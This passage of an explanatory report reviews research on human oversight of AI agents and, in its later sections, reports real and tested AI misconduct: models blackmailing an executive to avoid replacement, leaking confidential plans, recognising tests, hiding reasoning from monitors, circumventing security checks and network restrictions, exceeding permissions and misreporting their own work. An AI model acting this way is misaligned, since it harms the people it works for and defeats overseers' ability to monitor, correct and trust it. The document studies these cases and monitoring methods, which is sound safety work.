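People who missed a silent defect were usually confident in the code. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a successful repair. In the last three, it was 3.94 and 4.22. These ratings would have given an employer very little help in deciding which code to recheck.

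The 39% depends heavily on which bugs the researchers chose. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Nine of 12 people fixed this. In another, the code was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged classes that merely followed one another. Only one of 12 people fixed that.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

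### Plenty of checks, but the wrong ones

Most of the people who missed a defect had not been idle. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
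| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed another two defects without going through all of these stages.)

Participants most often missed bugs because their checks were generic, such as rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the charges task, neither check would necessarily have revealed the bug. Testing a cancelled charge was relevant to the task but would also have missed it. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total where it should have been zero. In five tasks, people produced this kind of evidence but misread it.

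People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had found the defect than their confidence was. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect.

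After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Part of the improvement may come from suspicion of the experiment itself. One participant said learning about a failure "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Engineers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on the errors they missed.

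Visible failures seem to have had a weaker effect on later tasks. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after a visible failure. They caught 12 of the 24 that came immediately after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful, but that a single success can undo the effect. Losing that extra care would explain a return to around 39%, the detection rate before a visible failure, but not a drop to 9%. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so chance probably played a part. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

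### How experienced developers review an agent's work

Professional developers are more skilled than most of these participants but also have more code to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

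Most of these developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into planning the task with it beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards, and in the review they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. One developer looked at the plan and the final result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
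- They skimmed the agent's code, explanations and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature written in a language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

An agent may not follow the plan it agreed with a developer, but she can still use the plan to check the finished code. She can miss mistakes if she checks only the plan and assumes that the code matches it. The developers had reason to be wary of agents' accounts of themselves. One estimated that about 10% of the time, an agent sounded very confident while giving the wrong reason for something it had done.

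The second shortcut fails when a defect is silent. One developer argued that people could stop reading an agent's code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure that these captured everything the designers wanted. That may be right, but the condition is hard to meet. Here, somebody would have had to think of testing the charge with an equal refund.

Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident if their answers were similar. This check is more useful when the agents tend to make different mistakes than when their mistakes overlap, as models' mistakes did in the comparison of more than 350 models described earlier.

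The developers reviewed some code closely. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, and another said such code sometimes needed stricter review than a colleague's. They were more relaxed about prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts in review as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read closely. Developers also found an agent's code harder to understand than their own.

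Interviews can show which shortcuts developers use, but not how many errors they miss. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the plan and the result easier to check. The same shortcuts would be riskier with an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

People who supervise web-browsing agents also rely on how sensible the agent's process looks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

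In the first, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the price for a child after failing to find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

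In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable-seeming process is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because one of the steps may still have gone wrong. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different tasks, so the errors in the checklist tasks may have been easier to catch.

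The third study compared the agent's standard display with a new one, which linked such a checklist to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Some of the counts below follow from the published percentages and averages:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
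| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display saved people time when they found an error, but they accepted just as many wrong answers. With the standard display, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a low confidence rating was a reason to check an answer again. That difference disappeared with the new display, so in Lee and See's terms, the overseers' resolution got worse.

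The ticks on the checklist may partly explain any rise in participants' confidence about wrong answers. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. The estimated rise was 0.85 standard deviations, but with so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.88.

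### Deferring to a model that knows more

The overseers described so far could have found the errors with enough time. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. An influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) seemed encouraging, because people who could consult a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone.

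Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts of that experiment. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who got it wrong (5.6). Participants did best when they hadn't consulted the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

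The transcripts are only indirect evidence for this, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. But the pattern did not appear in a second set of questions, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full. The explanation predicts this absence, because participants could not have known those answers in advance.

An invented example shows how the strategy can succeed without anyone judging the model's answers. Suppose an evaluator faces 100 questions and knows the answers to 40. The model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the rest. If *k* is the share of questions she knows and *m* is the model's accuracy, her score is

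*k* + (1 − *k*) × *m* = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82%

An overseer who reviewed a model's answers to 100 questions got 82% right, compared with 70% for the model alone. She corrected 12 of the model's 30 errors, all of them among the 40 questions she could have answered without it. On the other 60 questions, she accepted all of the model's answers.

Suppose a stronger model answers harder questions. It is right 90% of the time, and the evaluator knows only 5 answers in 100. Her score is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90, or 90.5%, compared with 90% for the model alone. She always corrects a share *k* of the model's errors, and that share has fallen from 40% to 5%. Yet her score has gone up, so someone who looked only at the scores would think oversight had improved.

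Deferring to the model may still be the best way for an overseer to answer a question she can't check, but it doesn't tell her when the model is wrong. A deceptive model could confine its errors to those questions, and she would then correct none of them.

The evaluator's share of known answers could also fall because she forgets what she used to know. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight depends on. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. Their paper reviews earlier research and reports no new data. However, one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty", and in their experiment skilled programmers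 found more of the hidden bugs.

### Can research make up for missing knowledge?

An evaluator who doesn't know an answer can try to look it up. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw the answer and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, and knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

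Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done as well by accepting all of its answers without doing any research.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. GPT-4's lists of suggested questions were of limited help. When the answer was wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

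Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But some increase would be reasonable. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an answer is wrong, and that a search would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to

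(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75) ≈ 21%

The searcher should become slightly more confident, even when the answer is wrong. She would be biased if her estimate of the chance of an error fell from 25% to 5%. The experiment doesn't establish how good people's searches were, so it can't show how much of the increase in confidence was excessive. It does show that 20 minutes of honest effort can leave people more confident without making them more accurate than the model they are checking.

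### Does a warm or personal manner lower people's guard?

People may be more likely to accept a wrong answer if it comes in a friendly tone. Three researchers ran two experiments on this and drew a different conclusion from each.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot with either a warm or a neutral manner gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

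People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some participants always checked and others never did. Those who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate than those who didn't, but searching the web showed no such benefit.

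*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which 407 people read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants then decided again.

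It used the same arguments with everyone, but its manner varied in two ways. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The personalised version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. These are the standardised effects, where 0 means no effect:

| Outcome | Warm manner | Personalised explanations | Extra effect of combining the two |
|---|---|---|---|
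| Loss of confidence in the experts | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Switching to reject the experts' budget | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.08 |

Only the effects in the first row were statistically significant. Warmth and personalisation each made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither.

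The second row measures reliance, and the assistant's manner made no detectable difference to it. Whichever version they talked to, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget later rejected it. Everyone heard the same counterarguments from an AI, so the experiment can't separate deference to the assistant from the strength of its arguments. It also can't show whether these people made a mistake, because the story had no right answer.

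Trust did not change significantly either. On average, participants rated their trust in the assistant's competence at 5.09 out of 7 for the neutral, impersonal version and between 4.79 and 4.87 for the others. The indirect effects of warmth and personalisation on persuasion, through trust, were both smaller than 0.01.

### Why the results disagree

In the quiz experiment, participants who didn't know which animal recognised itself first had little to go on except the chatbot's answer and tone, whereas those in the flood story experiment had an expert assessment and a series of counterarguments. Yazan and colleagues note that, in earlier work, warmth increased acceptance of AI answers mainly when people were uncertain. They add that a wrong decision about an imaginary city had no consequences for participants, so uncertainty may have mattered little to them.

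Measurement may also explain part of the difference, because a shift of a few points in confidence need not change a yes-or-no decision. Participants rated even the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 out of 7, so the emojis may have added little.

Findings on personalisation also conflict, partly because the word covers different things. Yazan and colleagues cite work in which trust rose when a system recommended products that matched what people wanted, but their own assistant personalised only its explanations, not its conclusions. Some apparent benefits may also come from not comparing personalised messages with untailored ones. In a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy, but the difference was no longer significant when a later experiment included people who received untailored messages.

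Neither experiment varied the assistant's apparent competence directly, so how much it matters is less clear. In the flood experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow it (a standardised effect of 0.21). But they rated their trust after making their decision, so some may have rated it higher because they had already agreed with the assistant. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that emojis made the warm version seem less competent.

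People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less than others did, but they were more likely to follow it when it disagreed with the experts. An engineer could likewise feel sceptical of her agent and still approve what it proposes. She also can't rely on flattery as a warning sign, because the assistant that shifted people's confidence the most used no praise or emojis and simply made its case in three bullet points.

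## How have developers and the public weighed alarming behaviour by real models?

In February 2023, soon after its launch, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened several users. It could search the web and write replies, but it could not carry out a threat. Microsoft treated the threats as a product fault. It said that long conversations could confuse the model and limited each conversation to five exchanges, then began relaxing the limit within a week.

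Developers now have to judge models that can send emails, run programs and work unsupervised for hours, so a model that writes an alarming message may also be able to act on it.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, which Nolan (2025) describes in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. In the best-known test, each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind. The model could accept its replacement or use the affair to prevent it.

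Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options.

Salib (2025) nevertheless takes the results seriously in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. In control runs without a threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. In versions that gave the models no explicit goal, they still blackmailed at high rates. When Anthropic prompted the models to consider whether they were being tested, they blackmailed less often in the runs where they suspected a test. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real use than in tests.

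The control runs, which many studies of scheming lack, make it unlikely that these models produce blackmail at random, but they don't show why the models blackmailed Kyle. A model might do so to keep itself running, to finish its task, or because blackmail is what usually happens next in this kind of story. Salib also argues that such situations arise often, since companies regularly replace their models, but few replacements also involve a secret affair and proof that persuasion has failed.

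Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review 19 studies, including these tests, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it measured all of it, and whether the findings would hold outside the experiment. They rated Anthropic's tests "weakly plausible" both as evidence that models try to preserve themselves and as evidence of strategic deception.

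On self-preservation, they object mainly to the forced choice. If harming someone is the only way to reach a goal, a model that does so may just be solving the problem it was given. Some models also justified their actions by citing the company's interests, not their own survival.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of danger. No study in the review received a stronger rating as evidence that a dangerous property exists. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to run a realistic test responsibly for the most dangerous properties. All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so any bias would more likely have raised these ratings than lowered them.

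The blackmail test is also a poor way to identify the more dangerous models because nearly all models fail it, and the earlier odds calculation for provoked threats showed why such a result is uninformative. Another Anthropic test, in which the model faced no threat of replacement, separates them better. The company using the model changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and a competitor asked the model for confidential plans. According to Salib, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the plans in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked them in 99% or 100%. A company choosing an email agent would learn more from these figures than from the blackmail rates.

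### Anthropic's explanation

When models from different companies fail in the same way, the cause may be in how they are trained. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for such a cause in Claude's training in *Teaching Claude Why*.

A language model first learns to continue text from many documents, and is then trained to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. For the Claude 4 models, most of this later training was ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it didn't prepare Claude to act as an agent with access to a company's emails, so Claude treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

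They offer two pieces of evidence. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the character it usually plays. When they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The second result shows that stories can change the behaviour, but it doesn't show that other stories caused it in the first place.

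Kutasov and colleagues also compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
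| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The chats in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues also prefer the chats because they look nothing like the test, which makes the improvement more likely to carry over to other situations. Training on near copies of the test can stop the tested behaviour without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

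Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The score is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios. Later models were not trained on such scenarios, but their training data may include descriptions of the test, which has been famous since 2025.

### Why good behaviour in tests counts for less

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives developers a more general reason to discount good results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

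A simple calculation shows how this could distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *x* of real cases, recognises a share *a* of test cases, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The test will then show a misconduct rate of

(1 − *a*) × *x*

If *x* is 10%, the measured rate of misconduct is 9.8% when the model recognises 2% of test cases and 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%. The developer would see misconduct fall by about a fifth, although the model's behaviour in real use hadn't changed. If the model recognised 95% of test cases, the measured rate would be only 0.5%. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and then the developer won't know how much to correct the measured rate.

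Bad results don't lose their value in the same way. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, evaluators probably underestimate its misconduct, as Salib argues. But Kutasov and colleagues' account suggests an exception, because a model that would have reason to behave well in an exam may play the villain if it thinks the test is a story.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, as "weakly implausible". In the study they considered strongest, models failed tests of situational awareness. But they stopped looking for studies in August 2025, a month before Apollo Research and OpenAI reported their results, so this part of their review is out of date.

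By September 2026, evaluation awareness had become an issue in the release of a flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The evidence included a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Transformer, a publication about AI, highlighted less reassuring findings in the same system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks). Astra was very good at recognising tests, much harder to monitor than earlier models, and able to change its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

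According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also found in one test that Astra could shorten its written reasoning disproportionately when it learned that a monitor would read it. OpenAI decided to release the model anyway, because in internal tests it was less likely than its predecessors to try to evade cybersecurity restrictions. This is a weak answer to the concern about evaluation awareness, because that evidence also comes from tests.

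Outside testing by the UK's AI Security Institute was less favourable. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, Mint reports in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results could be right if Astra behaves better in routine coding but worse in the unusual situations that the institute staged. The worse behaviour might hardly affect an average over 54,000 mostly ordinary tasks.

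### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had withdrawn a model from its own staff because of how it behaved in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which can work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. It once published its results outside the company, although its instructions were to share them only internally. Another time it got past a security check by a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own.

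In the second case, the model openly told the user that it was circumventing the check, and its private reasoning matched what it said. OpenAI still paused access because of the conduct. The model's honesty made the conduct easier to understand but did not justify letting it continue.

OpenAI then built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, not just each step, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

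This evidence supports a limited return better than it supports general confidence in the model. OpenAI gave no detection rates and judged the severity itself. In one "low-severity" case, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that other employees were using. A stricter overseer might have classed that as serious. The user also decides whether work should resume after an alert, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often skimmed their agents' work. OpenAI says it made the first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. This change could cause the safeguards to miss more real problems.

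At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the reasons OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. However, Mint reports that the model improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the decision a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

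The two Astra decisions are consistent if OpenAI's main standard is whether a model behaves better than the one before. On OpenAI's evidence, GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its scope than its predecessor, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse. This standard can stop behaviour from getting worse, but it doesn't show that the earlier model was safe enough.

OpenAI also responded broadly to an incident in September, when an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for all its most capable models until it had added precautions. It could justify this without believing that all of them were dangerous, because each could have exploited the same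 weak restriction if they shared it.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It raised the rating to "low" in the card for Opus 5.5, but still released the model. Those decisions can be consistent if the risk stayed below Anthropic's response threshold. But readers can't tell from the labels alone how much the estimated risk rose or how close it came to that threshold.

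In its 2026 decisions, OpenAI acted mainly on conduct, such as getting round restrictions and exceeding permissions. None of the decisions seems to have been based on a threat like Bing Chat's. The statements that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra were its reports of its own work, which may have sounded pleasant. This approach fits the evidence better than reacting to alarming language, because a false report can hide the conduct that an overseer needs to see.

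### Headlines and public opinion

Most people learn about such decisions from the news. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user". Gangwar (2026) reported the same decision under the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*. The headline makes the fault sound much more serious than Jain's wording does.

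Reports of Anthropic's explanation varied even more. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post in which Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Siddell (2026), in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, wrote that Claude had turned evil from reading too much science fiction. Anthropic had used "evil" to describe the AIs in the texts, but Siddell applied it to Claude. Siddell mentioned that the company was fictional, but not that the researchers had left Claude almost no other option.

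In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether humanlike wording affects how readers see AI. Their analysis covers 815 people in the United States without a background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles.

Most participants read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half of these explanations used humanlike wording and half avoided it. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

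Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratios described earlier, to compare how probable the results would be if the wording mattered with how probable they would be if it didn't. Across the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. The evidence on language models alone was weaker, with seven measures favouring no effect, five inconclusive, and one showing weak signs of an effect. The inconclusive measures included the two that matter most for reports of threats, which are fear of losing control of AI and how much responsibility AI itself bears for harm.

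Another 97 people read about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The second result is less certain than that Bayes factor would normally mean, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The evidence on fear of humans losing control of AI was again inconclusive. The blackmail report was one of three articles, so it may not have been the one that changed their minds.

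Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a report may matter more than its wording. That is reasonable for neutral explanations, but they didn't compare different accounts of the same alarming event. A headline writer who says a model turned evil changes the content as well as the wording, by adding a claim about the model's character. Such a claim might also affect opinions of other AIs, given the moral spillover found in the Ezal experiment.

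### Do developers overreact or underreact?

Some critics think that developers and journalists make staged threats sound more sinister than they are. The Next Web (2026) gave the simplest reading of Anthropic's explanation, which is that the test resembled a familiar story about a cornered AI and the model continued it. If that is right, the behaviour is not mysterious, and there is no need to suppose that the model had goals of its own.

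Anthropic's own wording partly supports this criticism. In 2025 its researchers wrote that the models had "calculated" misconduct "as the optimal path" rather than stumbling into it. A year later, Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude's behaviour largely to gaps in its training. Both accounts can be true, since a model can work out a plan while playing a character. But the first suggests that the model is a schemer, while the second suggests that it has a defect more training can reduce.

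The opposite criticism is that companies underreact because they want to sell their models. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected when the company stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given some extra training). Other experts praised the same policy update for its clearer risk categories. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is a stronger example, because the company had its own evidence that the model was harder to monitor.

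A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its concern than its statements. OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* argues that this is a more honest measure of the remaining risk than any launch claim. The extra computing suggests that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the monitoring works, especially on a model that can alter its visible reasoning.

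Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI commercially too. Asianet Newsable notes that the news came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model. But releasing Astra would have carried risks for the company. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Commercial pressure didn't prevail in this case, but it's unclear whether OpenAI would have made the same choice without the legal and political pressure.

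Commercial pressure can also affect a model long before its release. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at this. But OpenAI had found that the same persistence could lead its long-horizon model to look for ways round restrictions.

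## What makes overseers' judgements fit the evidence better?

If an intervention makes overseers reject more bad outputs, it may have made them better judges or only more suspicious. To find out which, we have to measure how often they reject good outputs too. For example, a user who never let OpenAI's long-horizon model resume work after an alert would prevent further misconduct but would also get no more work from it.

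### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory sorts an overseer's decisions into four kinds. Suppose the engineer reviews 100 of her agent's outputs, half of them bad:

| | 50 bad outputs | 50 good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| She rejects the output | 25 hits | 8 false alarms |
| She accepts the output | 25 misses | 42 correct rejections |

("Correct rejection" is a confusing name, because the engineer accepts the output. What she rejects is the idea that something is wrong with it.)

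She rejects 50% of the bad outputs and 16% of the good ones. Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1, her d′ is 1.

Her manager then warns her that agents are unreliable, and she starts rejecting 84% of the bad outputs and 50% of the good ones. Her hits rise from 25 to 42, but her false alarms also rise from 8 to 25. Her d′ is still 1, and she still judges 67 of the 100 outputs correctly. The warning has lowered her response threshold without making her any better at telling good outputs from bad. If the manager had instead shown her a useful test, she might have rejected 84% of the bad outputs and still only 16% of the good ones, which would give her a d′ of 2 and 84 correct judgements.

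A lower threshold can still be worthwhile if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. But when bad outputs are rare, most of the extra rejections are false alarms. If only 20 outputs in 1,000 are bad, the manager's warning leads the overseer to catch about 7 more of them and to reject about 333 more good ones.

### When most alarms are false

An engineer who can't read everything her agent does may depend on a monitor that raises an alarm. Designers usually set safety alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that nothing serious is missed. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most of these alarms are therefore false. Operators come to trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

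*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which between 85% and 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings were invalid. It also cites an 83% rate of false alerts in computer security, though this figure comes from a vendor, Vectra AI.

Even a fairly good monitor can produce such figures. If a monitor flags 90% of an agent's harmful actions and 5% of its harmless ones, and one action in 1,000 is harmful, then 1,000 actions will produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 18, but fewer than 2% of alarms are true. An engineer who stops answering them is right that most are false, but she will probably also ignore a true one.

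*Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001), an experiment with students, distinguished two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means acting on an alarm, while reliance, in this narrower sense, means trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm (*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*).

In Meyer's experiment, students sorted items in a task that resembled running a production line, with a warning light that gave useful information to only some of them. The students adjusted only partly to how informative the light was, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with other information about the item. The students also did not make the best use of valid warnings.

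The distinction matters because an overseer can misjudge a monitor's alarms but judge its silence correctly, or the reverse. With the monitor just described, most alarms are false, but when there is no alarm, the chance of harm is only about 1 in 9,500. The engineer would be right to rely on that silence for the kinds of harm the monitor can detect, but it gives her no evidence about defects the monitor can't detect.

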